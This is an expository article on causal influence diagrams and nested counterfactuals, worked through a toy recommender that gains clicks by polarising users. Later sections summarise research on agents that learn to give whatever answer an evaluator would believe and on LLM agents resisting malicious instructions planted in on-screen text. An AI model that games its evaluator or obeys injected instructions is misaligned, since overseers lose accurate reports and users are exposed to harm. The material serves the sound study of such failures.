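# Causal influence diagrams and nested counterfactuals: how to model an agent and compute what its utility would have been

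## Structural causal models and influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Some nodes stand for choices an agent makes, some for the quantities the agent tries to maximise, and the rest for whatever else matters to the outcome. The arrows run from causes to effects. Decision analysts drew the first influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have used causal influence diagrams to predict how a machine learning system will behave once training has fitted it to an objective.

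*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) illustrates the use of these diagrams with a recommender system that picks posts for a user and scores points for clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests without polarising the user, even though a polarised user may click more predictably. If the system would have received fewer clicks had its posts left the user's opinions unchanged, then part of its score came from changing those opinions. Nobody can run this comparison directly, because it needs a user who reads the posts the system actually chose while holding the opinions he or she would have had after reading blander ones.

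Computing what an agent's utility would have been requires a model of how each variable would have differed under changes that never happened. The usual choice is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed.

### Functions, settings and interventions

In a structural causal model, a fixed function computes each variable from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own random input. Everitt and colleagues, following Pearl, write the model as ⟨ℰ, V, F, P⟩. V is the set of variables that the model explains. ℰ is the set of random inputs, or exogenous variables, which the model does not explain, with one for each member of V. F is the set of functions, and P is a probability distribution over ℰ that makes the exogenous variables independent of one another. No variable may depend on itself, either directly or through a chain of functions.

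One assignment of values to all the exogenous variables is a setting, written ε. Chance enters only in which setting occurs. Given ε, one can work through the functions from causes to effects and arrive at a definite value W(ε) for every variable W. The probability that W = w is then the total probability of the settings that produce w:

Pr(W = w) = Σ P(ε), summed over all settings ε with W(ε) = w.

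An intervention replaces a variable's function and leaves all other functions unchanged. The simplest kind, do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x, which gives the submodel M_x. A soft intervention replaces the function for X with another function of the same parents and random input. The potential response Y_x(ε) is the value Y takes in setting ε after do(X = x).

Here is a two-variable model with invented numbers. Let D be the post a user reads, 0 for neutral and 1 for political. A coin flip, ε^D, determines which post the user sees. Let O be the user's opinion afterwards, 0 for moderate and 1 for strong. The random input ε^O is the type of user, and there are four types.

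| Kind of user (ε^O) | O if D = 0 | O if D = 1 | Probability in model A | Probability in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strong | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Swayed by the political post | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Put off by the political post | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Always moderate | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In a setting where the coin picks the political post and the reader is of the swayed kind, D = 1 and O = 1. Under do(D = 0), the coin no longer matters, and the function for O gives O_0 = 0. Because ε is unchanged, O_0 describes what would have happened to this same reader, whereas a fresh draw of ε would describe a different reader.

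### Why conditional probabilities are not enough

Models A and B give the same results for any experiment that shows each user one post. In both, 30% of users hold strong opinions after a neutral post and 60% after a political one. But the models differ on how likely it is that a user who holds a strong opinion after the political post would have held a moderate one after the neutral post. Such a user is either always strong or swayed, and only a swayed user would have been moderate. The probability that the user is swayed is 0.30/0.60, or 50%, in model A and 0.42/0.60, or 70%, in model B. Other models with the same 30% and 60% give probabilities from 50% to 100%.

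Conditional probabilities give the frequency of each opinion after each post, but they don't determine how one user's potential responses to the two posts are related. The functions and the distribution over settings specify that relationship.

The statistician Philip Dawid considers this a reason to distrust the functions. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014), he imagines deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. Let Y_1 and Y_0 be the logarithm of the headache's duration with and without aspirin, each normally distributed with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. The effect on one person, Y_1 − Y_0, then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, aspirin changes the log duration by the same amount for everyone, but if ρ = 0, it may help one person and harm another. We can never observe both durations for the same headache, so no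 data can determine ρ. The decision doesn't require ρ either, because the sufferer only needs to compare the two distributions and pick the better one.

That seems right for the aspirin, and for any choice that depends only on how outcomes are distributed under each action. Dawid grants that some form of counterfactual logic appears unavoidable when we ask what caused an outcome that has already occurred, as when a court assigns blame, and he adds that people underrate how hard such cases are to model. The question about the recommender's clicks is also about something that has already happened, so it is hard to see how to pose it without functions. But those functions are assumptions. Some counterfactuals have the same value in every model that fits the data, but where the value differs between A and B, an answer is only as well supported as the reason for preferring one of them.

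*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three levels called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns P(y | x), the probability of y given that x is observed. Doing concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if an action brings about x. Imagining concerns P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x when in fact x′ and y′ occurred. A driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking a question about doing, and one who wonders afterwards whether braking hard prevented an accident is asking a question about imagining.

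Observational and interventional predictions can easily differ. If a recommender sends political posts to people who already hold strong opinions, the posts and the opinions will be correlated in its logs even if no post has ever changed a mind. Models A and B make the same observational and interventional predictions, and differ only in their counterfactuals.

### Reading dependence off the graph

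Some questions can be answered from the graph alone. A directed path from X to Y follows the direction of the arrows at every step, and by convention every node has a directed path of length zero to itself. The descendants of X are the nodes other than X that can be reached from X by a directed path. If there is no directed path from X to Y, an intervention on X cannot change Y in any setting.

Information also travels against the arrows, and for that one needs d-separation, a rule for telling from the graph when one variable carries no news about another. Take a path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of its arrows, and a set Z of nodes whose values one already knows. Z d-separates the path if any of these holds:

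- the path contains a chain X → W → Y or a fork X ← W → Y whose middle node W is in Z;
- the path contains a collider X → W ← Y, and neither W nor any descendant of W is in Z;
- an endpoint of the path is in Z.

Z d-separates two sets of nodes if it d-separates every path between them. The two sets are then independent given Z for any functions or probabilities attached to the graph. If Z leaves some path open, the sets are d-connected, and at least one choice of probabilities, though not necessarily every choice, makes them dependent given Z.

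*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a fitness tracker system that recommends a calorie intake and knows the user's step count. Physical activity affects both the step count and the user's fitness, and a separate estimate of walking distance is calculated from the step count alone. Every path from the distance estimate to activity runs through the step count, so the estimate adds no information about activity if the system already has the count. Observing a collider, by contrast, can make its independent causes dependent. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. They are independent until someone hears the alarm, after which news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. A phone call from the security company has the same effect as hearing the alarm, because the call is a descendant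 of the alarm.

### Influence diagrams

Unlike structural causal models, influence diagrams mark which variables are somebody's choices and which are things somebody wants. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates their invention to the mid-1970s and describes an influence diagram as a single picture that replaces awkward work with decision trees, which need a branch for every combination of choices and events. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) traces the first use to 1973, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the Defense Intelligence Agency to see whether more intelligence resources were worth having. A colleague named Miller invented the notation and Ronald Howard the name, though the field treats a later paper by Howard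 and James Matheson as the founding one.

The diagrams have three kinds of node. Rectangles are decisions, ovals are chance variables, and diamonds are utilities (also called "value nodes"), whose sum the decision-maker wants to maximize. An arrow into a chance node means probabilistic dependence, and an arrow into a utility node means that the utility is a function of the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the decision-maker will know the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when choosing.

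Bielza and colleagues illustrate this with an oil prospector who must decide whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. The volume of oil and the decision to test both have arrows into the seismic result, and the result has an arrow into the decision to drill. The volume of oil also has an arrow into the payoff from drilling, but none into the decision to drill, because the prospector cannot see underground. Solving the diagram means finding the rule for testing and drilling with the highest expected utility.

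Artificial intelligence researchers did not widely adopt influence diagrams at first. In *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl (2005) attributes this to the original version's lack of a formal foundation, and explains how research came to focus instead on Bayesian networks, which are graphs with only chance nodes.

### The merger with causal models

In these early diagrams, an arrow into a chance node stood for dependence, not necessarily causation. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, illustrate the difference with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side the bettor picks, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. But on any given toss, switching the bet changes whether the bettor wins.

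To fix this, they defined cause in terms of decisions. A set of variables C causes x, relative to some decisions, if those decisions can change x but cannot change it further once the values of C are given, and if no smaller part of C is enough. Causal claims therefore depend on which decisions are being considered. A person's genotype counts as a cause of lung cancer only relative to some decision that could alter it, such as using a future gene therapy.

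Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, object that Pearl took the idea of a clean intervention for granted. Suppose an experimenter tests whether wealth brings happiness by making someone wealthy with money that the person knows is stolen. For most people the theft would affect happiness directly, so the gift is not a clean intervention on wealth. Recognizing this already requires some knowledge of causes.

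The 1994 paper also used the name "causal influence diagram", but in a weaker sense than the present one. It required only that a node's parents account for all of the decisions' influence on that node. If no decision could affect either of two variables, an arrow between them could still point from effect to cause.

Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form, which generalises an earlier idea of Howard's, was more useful for counterfactuals. Every chance node downstream of a decision becomes a deterministic function, and the uncertainty moves into a new node, a mapping variable, whose values are all the possible ways for the effect to depend on its causes. For smoking and lung cancer there are four, matching the four kinds of user in the table. In general, a mapping variable has up to r^q values if the effect has r values and its causes have q combinations of values. By the count in their 1995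 paper, a yes-or-no effect of a yes-or-no decision takes two probabilities in an ordinary diagram and three with the mapping variable, and the extra probability distinguishes model A from model B.

The same paper equates Pearl's random inputs with mapping variables. It concludes that an ordinary influence diagram is enough for making decisions but not for counterfactual reasoning.

In 2002 Dawid proposed what he called a functional influence diagram, in which chance and utility nodes have functions and a decision node has none until an agent picks one. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Dawid, who was himself skeptical of counterfactuals.

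Decision analysts had drawn influence diagrams for the person who would make the choice. In 2019, a preprint by Everitt and colleagues instead used them for an outsider who wants to know what a trained system has an incentive to observe or control. It covered a single decision and required every arrow to be causal, but it gave the nodes conditional probabilities rather than the functions needed to compute counterfactuals. Ryan Carey and co-authors wrote a second preprint in 2020, and the 2021 paper combined material from both.

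The 2021 paper calls Dawid's hybrid a structural causal influence model, because "structural causal model" is a more common term than "functional model". In the paper's small version of the recommender, the post D has an arrow into the user's opinion O, and both have arrows into the clicks U. Given functions for O and U and a rule for choosing the post, one can answer the question about the clicks by computing the nested counterfactual U_{O_d}. This is the clicks that the post the system actually chose would get if the user had the opinion that some other post d would have produced.

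## How to model an agent with decision and utility nodes

A structural causal influence model assigns no function to the decision, so one can try different rules for choosing posts in the same world and compare the results.

### The formal definition

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced the model under this name. In the version that Everitt and colleagues published a year later, it is a tuple ⟨𝒢, ℰ, F, P⟩:

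- 𝒢 is a causal influence diagram without cycles. Each variable has finitely many possible values, utilities are real numbers, and no arrow leaves a utility node.
- ℰ contains one exogenous variable for every node, including the decisions.
- F contains a function for every node except the decisions.
- P is the distribution over ℰ, which again makes the exogenous variables independent.

The independence requirement limits what a modeller can leave out. Suppose a user's mood affects both opinion and clicks. If the diagram omits mood, its effect has to enter through the random inputs of both variables, which makes those inputs correlated and violates the requirement. The modeller therefore has to give mood its own node, with arrows into opinion and clicks, even if the agent never observes it.

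### Building the running example

The following sections use one example, a small recommender with four variables and invented numbers. T is 1 if the user is susceptible to polarising content and 0 otherwise. D is the post, 0 for neutral and 1 for polarising. O is the user's opinion afterwards, 1 if polarised and 0 if not. U is the number of clicks.

Each variable needs a definite place in time. A recommender's posts may both depend on a user's opinions and change them, so a single "opinion" node would create a cycle in the graph. Everitt and colleagues avoid this in their larger recommender diagram by using one node for the user's original opinions and another for the opinions after the posts. Here, T comes before the post and O comes after it.

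A causal arrow goes from X to Y if changing X, while holding Y's other parents fixed, could change Y. A user's susceptibility (T) and the post (D) both affect the opinion (O), so T and D have arrows into O. T, D and O all have arrows into U.

The system sees T before it chooses, so T has an arrow into D, called an information link. Information links show what the agent knows, whether or not the knowledge is useful. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance, so that number has a link to the decision. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't know about it in advance, so it has no link. The lecturer has also read the reviews of a recent paper, so the reviews have a link even though they don't affect attendance or test results.

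**Functions.** A user is susceptible with probability 0.4, so T = ε^T, where ε^T is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The other two functions are

O = T·D

U = D + 3·O·T + D·O.

Only susceptible users who read a polarising post become polarised. A polarising post gets one click from anyone. A polarised opinion adds three clicks if the user is susceptible, and one more if the post is polarising. Neither function uses its random input, so ε^O and ε^U can each have a single value.

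The function for U has to cover every combination of its parents' values, including combinations that never arise on their own:

| T | D | O | U | Arises without an intervention on O? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

The four "No" rows are the reason for writing functions. For example, the row with T = 1, D = 1 and O = 0 gives the number of clicks a polarising post would have got from a susceptible user whose opinion had stayed moderate. The system's logs will never contain such a user, so the value has to come from an experiment that changes opinions in some other way, or from knowledge of why people click.

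Everitt and colleagues say one limitation of their approach is that it requires knowing the causal relationships. They add that a designer often knows many of these already, because they follow from how the agent and its objective are built. This is true of the arrow from T to D, since the designer decides what the system sees, but much less true of the arrow from O to U.

**Utility nodes.** If the aim is to predict what training will produce, the utility node U should represent whatever the training rewards. The recommender's designers may want users to stay unpolarised, but if they reward clicks, then U is clicks. If U also included the designers' wishes, the diagram would describe a different system.

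### Adding a policy

A policy π is a function from the agent's observations and ε^D to a decision. Adding it to F turns the model ℳ into an ordinary structural causal model:

ℳ_π = ⟨ℰ, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩.

Every variable now has a function, so interventions and potential responses have their usual meaning. ℰ and P don't depend on the policy, so one can also hold a setting fixed and change the policy to ask how the same user would have fared with a different recommender.

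In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues relate causal graphs and influence diagrams to two stances described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A causal graph can represent the physical stance, which treats a system as a mechanism, and an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance, which treats the system as something that chooses based on its goals.

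The expected utility of π is the average of U over settings, with U computed in ℳ_π:

𝔼_π[U] = Σ P(ε)·U(ε).

An optimal policy is one that makes this as large as possible. Take π1, the policy of always posting polarising content. If ε^T = 1, then T = 1, D = 1, O = 1 and U = 5. If ε^T = 0, then T = 0, D = 1, O = 0 and U = 1. The expected utility is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Under π0, which never posts polarising content, U is 0 in every setting. Two observations and two actions allow four policies that don't randomise:

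| Policy | D if T = 0 | D if T = 1 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0: never polarising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polarising only for users who aren't susceptible | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Polarising only for susceptible users | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| π1: always polarising | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

π1 is optimal because the polarising post gets more clicks from each kind of user, 1 against 0 and 5 against 0. It also ignores T, so a recommender that couldn't see T would do just as well. The link from T to D stays in the diagram anyway, since the system does see T and some of the other policies use it.

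### Private randomness and the number of decisions

A randomised policy gets its randomness from ε^D. For instance, ε^D could be a fair coin, with the system posting polarising content on heads. This policy has an expected utility of 1.3, halfway between those of π0 and π1. Randomising can't beat the best fixed policy here, because the result is always an average of the fixed policies' expected utilities. The coin is private, meaning that ε^D is independent of every other random input, so the system can't learn anything about the user from it.

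The modeller chooses the distribution of ε^D, and that choice restricts the available policies. With one fair coin, the system can post polarising content to a given kind of user with probability 0, ½ or 1, but not ⅓. It can also use the same coin in different ways, such as posting polarising content to everybody on heads, or to susceptible users on heads and to the rest on tails. These two policies have the same action probabilities and expected clicks, but their nested counterfactuals can differ.

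The example has one decision. Everitt and colleagues say a single decision is adequate for supervised learning, for contextual bandits (where a system sees some information, acts once and gets a reward), and for choosing a policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over many steps. A recommender that shows a series of posts fits if D is the plan for the whole series, or if the modeller assumes fixed policies for the later posts, which turns those decisions into chance nodes. Models with several open decisions need additional rules.

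### Arrows that fit the probabilities but not the causes

It is easy to build a model that predicts everything the recommender will do and still gets the causes wrong. Replace the function for clicks in the running example with

U′ = D + 4·T·D

and delete the arrow from O to the clicks. Because O = T·D whenever nobody intervenes on it, U and U′ are equal in every setting under every policy. Logs can't distinguish the two models, and neither can an experiment that assigns posts at random.

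If a susceptible user reads a polarising post and we intervene to keep the opinion moderate, the original model gives 1 click and the rival gives 5. In the rival, a polarised opinion is a side effect that adds no clicks. Anyone using that model to calculate how many clicks came from changing people's opinions would get zero, only because of the missing arrow.

Everitt and colleagues make the same point in an appendix with two pairs of diagrams. In one pair, a decision affects X and X affects the utility, but one diagram omits the arrow from X to the utility. Both diagrams give the same joint distribution under every policy, and both count as causal by Heckerman and Shachter's weaker standard, since everything the decision can affect is downstream of it. Only the diagram with the arrow shows that the agent could gain by controlling X.

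In the other pair of diagrams, the error is upstream of the decision. Y is random and influences X in the true diagram, but the faulty one reverses the arrow, so that X is random and influences Y. For example, suppose Y is a user's loneliness and X is late-night browsing, which the recommender observes. If loneliness causes the browsing, making the user less lonely could change which posts the system picks. With the arrow reversed, there is no directed path from loneliness to the posts, so the same intervention does not affect them. Again, the probabilities are identical under every policy, and both diagrams meet the weaker standard.

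This is why Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to be causal, including those between variables that no decision can affect. The weaker standard seems enough for choosing well, but nested counterfactuals involve interventions on variables such as O, which nobody in the model can set directly. For each arrow, the modeller should ask what would happen if someone changed the variable at its tail. Knowing whether that variable helps to predict the one at the head does little to answer this, as the rival model shows.

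Causal diagrams have a fixed set of arrows, and Everitt and colleagues note that they work poorly when the causal relationships change over time.

### The real environment and the agent's beliefs

The functions and probabilities can describe the environment as it is or as the agent believes it to be. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) write ℳ* for the model of the real environment and ℳ^A for the agent's own model. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and occasionally repeats their mistake. Another has linesmen who are always right, but he believes somebody has bribed them, so he disregards their report and disallows a good goal. Both referees are honest, but only the first has an accurate model. The second has all the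 information he needs, but his model lacks the arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's report.

The difference matters for the recommender even when it doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose the system's own model has O = 0 whatever it posts, because it doesn't represent the effect of posts on opinions. The model predicts one click from every user for a polarising post and none for a neutral post, so the system still follows π1. It gets 2.6 clicks per user on average instead of the predicted 1, because part of its score in the real environment depends on changing people's opinions.

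Which model to use therefore depends on the question. A model of the real environment is the right one for predicting what behaviour training will favour, because the rewards come from that environment. Carey and colleagues reason this way when they predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. To work out what the agent is trying to bring about, we need to consider its beliefs, because a model of the real environment can give the wrong answer.

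Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that connects an agent's capability to the accuracy of its model. An agent is robustly capable if its policy stays optimal after any change to the distributions in its environment. For almost all environments that meet certain conditions, an agent that approaches robust capability must have a model that approaches the true one. One of the conditions is that the decision affects nothing that in turn affects the utility. The running example violates this condition, because the post changes the opinion and the opinion changes the clicks. Any model in which an agent gains by influencing something else first also violates it, and questions about manipulation require such models. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to these cases, but the claim that a capable recommender like this one must have an accurate model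 of how it gets its clicks needs a separate argument.

Their own subject is training an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't check. In one of their diagrams, a system uses reported measurements to answer questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the utility node. Without that arrow, any reward for answers about sunshine has to depend on an evaluator's best guess.

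Friedl and colleagues then compare an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, both kinds of agent can get a perfect score in training, and a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either. For example, a system that labels code as correct or faulty can learn either to find faults or to predict which faults an engineer would notice. The difference appears only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

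The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible after perfect feedback, but not how likely it is. Real training methods may well favour one kind of agent over the other, and the theorem does not cover methods that reward the system based on its internal workings. The proof also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Its models use conditional probabilities rather than functions, so they can represent changes in the environment but not nested counterfactuals.

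### A rule for placing utility nodes

When designers write a system's objective, they know which variables it depends on. A person's utility is harder to specify, because somebody has to find out what the person cares about and in which combinations. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that the causal graph should guide that inquiry.

He defines the value of x given y as what x adds to the utility of y: u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y). His condition is that, given a variable's direct effects, nothing except its own causes should change what it adds. For example, a doctor may be deciding whether to give an antibiotic to a patient who may be prone to an adverse reaction. That risk matters to the decision, but if we suppose that the reaction has or hasn't occurred, the risk makes no further difference to the value of having given the drug.

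If the condition holds, total value is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects. The diagram therefore has one utility node for each variable that has value of its own, with arrows from that variable and each of its direct effects. In the antibiotic example, symptom relief, the adverse reaction, the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare each get a utility node, but giving the drug does not, because it matters only for its effects.

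The recommender's score happens to have this form. Apart from the information link, T and D each directly affect only O. Under the rule, D gets a utility node with arrows from D and O and the value D + D·O, and T gets one with arrows from T and O and the value 3·O·T. These values sum to U, so every policy has the same utility as before. This treats clicks only as a score. If clicks are instead an event in the world and the only thing of value, they get the only utility node.

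Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to assign values to. If no variable has more than three direct effects, Vassend's bound gives at most 20 × 2⁴ = 320 questions instead.

The rule works only if the graph includes every effect that any two of its variables share. Someone might value orange juice regardless of what medicine they take, and then learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Vassend would add the side effect to the graph and revise only the terms it affects. This is sensible, but when a person's preferences break the condition, we can't tell from the rule whether the graph is missing an effect or the person just doesn't value things that way. Vassend presents the condition as a standard that preferences should often meet, and supports it with proofs and worked examples rather than evidence about people's actual preferences.

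### Diagrams drawn by language models, and software

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw the diagrams themselves while working as agents that operate a phone or run code. Given a task and a list of possible actions, the agent builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows, and a checker looks for cycles and disconnected parts. The program then converts the diagram to text and puts it in the agent's prompt. Before each action, the agent works out where it is in the diagram and what might follow. Afterwards, it can revise the diagram based on what it has seen.

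The researchers tested this on 35 risky phone tasks, 4,050 cases of harmful code and 176 harmful tasks of other kinds. These are the rates at which agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused:

| Benchmark | Refusals with revision | Refusals with the initial diagram only | Gain over an earlier safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench (phone tasks) | 80.0% | 37.1% | 54 points |
| RedCode-Exec (harmful code) | 46.9% | 46.4% | 16 points |
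| AgentHarm (other harmful tasks) | 86.9% | 85.2% | 13 points |

Revising the diagram mattered in the phone tasks because the danger often appeared partway through. In one task, the user tells the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the messages turn out to be plans for a theft. Harmful code, by contrast, is visible from the start, so the initial diagram already covers it.

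The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. On harmless phone tasks, it also lowered the completion rates of agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by up to 14% compared with the baselines, mostly because the agents asked for consent before reading messages. In ten other tasks, text on the screen contained malicious instructions. The GPT-4o agent resisted them in seven tasks, compared with one under the earlier safety prompt, but the Gemini 1.5 Pro agent using the method resisted them in only one. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini and another model, Qwen2.5, sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the malicious text.

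These diagrams have no functions or probabilities, so nobody can compute an optimal policy from them, let alone a counterfactual. The checker tests only whether a graph is well formed, so a graph can pass with every arrow backwards. The gains are good evidence that agents behave more safely when they have to lay out consequences first, but weaker evidence that the causal structure itself helps, because the main comparisons don't include an agent that gets the same list of nodes without the arrows.

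The functions for building the diagrams came from PyCID, a Python library that Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) presented in *PyCID*. A user lists the arrows, marks the decision and utility nodes, and supplies the probabilities or functions. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page lists methods for finding optimal policies, studying the effects of interventions and checking a graph for several kinds of incentive. It also covers models with more than one agent. But *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the library as handling only the first two levels of the causal hierarchy, seeing and doing. Nested counterfactuals belong to the third level, so users have to go through the settings of the random inputs and apply the functions themselves. This takes little work in the running example, because under π0 or π1 the only random input that matters is ε^T, which has two values.

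## What a nested counterfactual means and how to evaluate it

An ordinary intervention gives a variable a value that somebody picked in advance, such as O = 0. A nested counterfactual gives it the value it would have had under some other intervention, and that value can differ from one setting to the next. Everitt and colleagues define it one setting at a time:

U_{X_d}(ε) = U_x(ε), where x = X_d(ε).

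In a setting ε, we first apply do(D = d) and record the value x that X takes. We then undo do(D = d), so that D follows its policy again, and apply do(X = x) in the same setting. The resulting utility is U_{X_d}(ε).

Often we want to compare a policy with another policy rather than with a single post d, since a policy can treat different users differently. In that case X takes its value from a model in which the decision follows π′, and the expected utility is

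𝔼_π[U_{X_π′}] = Σ P(ε)·U_x(ε), with x = X_π′(ε) and U_x(ε) computed in ℳ_π.

The policy π on the expectation makes the decision when we compute the utility, and π′ only supplies a value for X. In the recommender, the user reads and clicks on the post that π chose, but holds the opinion that π′ would have produced. Any variable downstream of X responds to the value that π′ supplied.

Both calculations use the same ε. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) defines a causal world as a model paired with one realisation of its background variables. In these terms, a nested counterfactual involves the worlds (ℳ_π′, ε) and (ℳ_π, ε), which have different policies but the same ε. For the recommender, the same ε means the same person on the same occasion.

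### Evaluating it in two runs

The definition translates directly into a procedure:

1. Draw a setting ε from P.
2. Run the model under π′ and record X. Call this the inner run.
3. Run the model under π in the same setting, but hold X at the recorded value, and record U. Call this the outer run.
4. Repeat with new settings and average the recorded values of U.

Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, use this procedure on structural causal models whose functions are neural networks fitted to data. One can also rewrite a nested counterfactual as a sum over simpler ones and estimate each term, but they point out that the sum can be slow to compute and that the errors in its terms compound. In their estimation experiments, they drew a million samples from each trained model.

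For π0 (never polarising) and π1 (always polarising), one can skip the sampling and weight the two values of ε^T by their probabilities:

| Quantity | ε^T (probability) | O in the inner run | D in the outer run | U in the outer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U_{O_π1} under π0 | 1 (0.4) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| U_{O_π1} under π0 | 0 (0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U_{O_π0} under π1 | 1 (0.4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U_{O_π0} under π1 | 0 (0.6) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

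Therefore 𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] = 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2, and 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}] = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If we estimated the first expectation from 10,000 random draws instead of the table, the standard error would be about 0.015.

A recommender that always posts polarising content gets 2.6 clicks per user. If the same users had read the same posts with the opinions they would have had after neutral posts, it would have got 1 click per user, which is the value of the nested counterfactual. The other 1.6 clicks came from changing users' opinions, which is called an indirect effect in mediation analysis.

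The value 1.2 is for a recommender that never posts polarising content but whose users hold the opinions that polarising posts would have given them. Its susceptible users click three times on neutral posts, and the rest don't click at all.

For susceptible users, both answers depend on values of U that the system's logs can't confirm.

### Drawing the opinion from the wrong person

Suppose an analyst has logs from two groups of users, one served by π0 and the other by π1. In the π1 group, 40% of users became polarised. To estimate 𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}], the analyst assigns each user in the π0 group an opinion drawn at random, polarised with probability 0.4, and predicts the clicks.

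This gives 0.48 instead of 1.2. Under π0, a user who is both susceptible and polarised clicks three times. When we draw O separately from T, a user is both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. But π1 polarises exactly the susceptible users, so the right probability is 0.4. The separate draw makes some users polarised whom no post would have polarised, and it leaves some susceptible users moderate.

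This mistake doesn't always change the result. For 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}], drawing O separately gives the correct value of 1, because every user has O = 0 under π0, so it makes no difference whose opinion we use. You can catch the mistake by using the same policy in both runs. Forcing the opinion to the value it already has shouldn't change anything, so π1 paired with itself should give 2.6, but separate draws give 1.88.

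### Changing the decision as well

In U_{O_d}, D is set to d only in the inner run, which determines the value of O used in the outer run. Another easy mistake is to set D to d in the outer run as well. The outer run would then repeat the inner run, and the result would be U_d. This mistake gives 2.6 instead of 1.2 for d = 1 under π0, and 0 instead of 1 for d = 0 under π1.

Different authors put the outer decision in different places in the notation. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) puts it in the subscript. In the paper's example, X is how much someone exercises, M is cholesterol and Y is cardiovascular disease. Y_{x′,M_x} is the disease outcome for a person who exercises at level x′ but has the cholesterol that level x would have produced. If the two levels are the same, Y_{x,M_x} equals Y_x. Everitt and colleagues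 leave the outer decision out of the subscript because the policy determines it. Their U_{O_d} in the model ℳ_π would be U_{d*,O_d} in the longer notation, where d* is the decision π gives in that setting.

Nobody can run this comparison on a recommender's users, but some systems allow experiments of this kind. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study cases in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of an input for the same unit. For example, if two assessors each get a copy of a job application, an experimenter can change the applicant's name on only one copy. A counterfactual can have a clear mathematical definition even when nobody can run the experiment, so Park and Lee list the capabilities such an experiment requires. In the recommender, the same post affects both the user's opinions and the user's clicks, so the nested counterfactual has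 to be computed from the model.

### Policies that toss a coin

Setting the decision to a constant d in the inner run involves no randomness, but using a second policy π′ there may. If it does, the probability of each action is not enough to determine the answer.

Suppose both policies toss a fair coin and post polarising content half the time. To evaluate the nested counterfactual, we also need to know what each policy does on heads. If both post polarising content on heads, they choose the same post in every setting. The outer run then holds the opinion at the value it would have had anyway, and the expected number of clicks is 1.3, the same as without any intervention.

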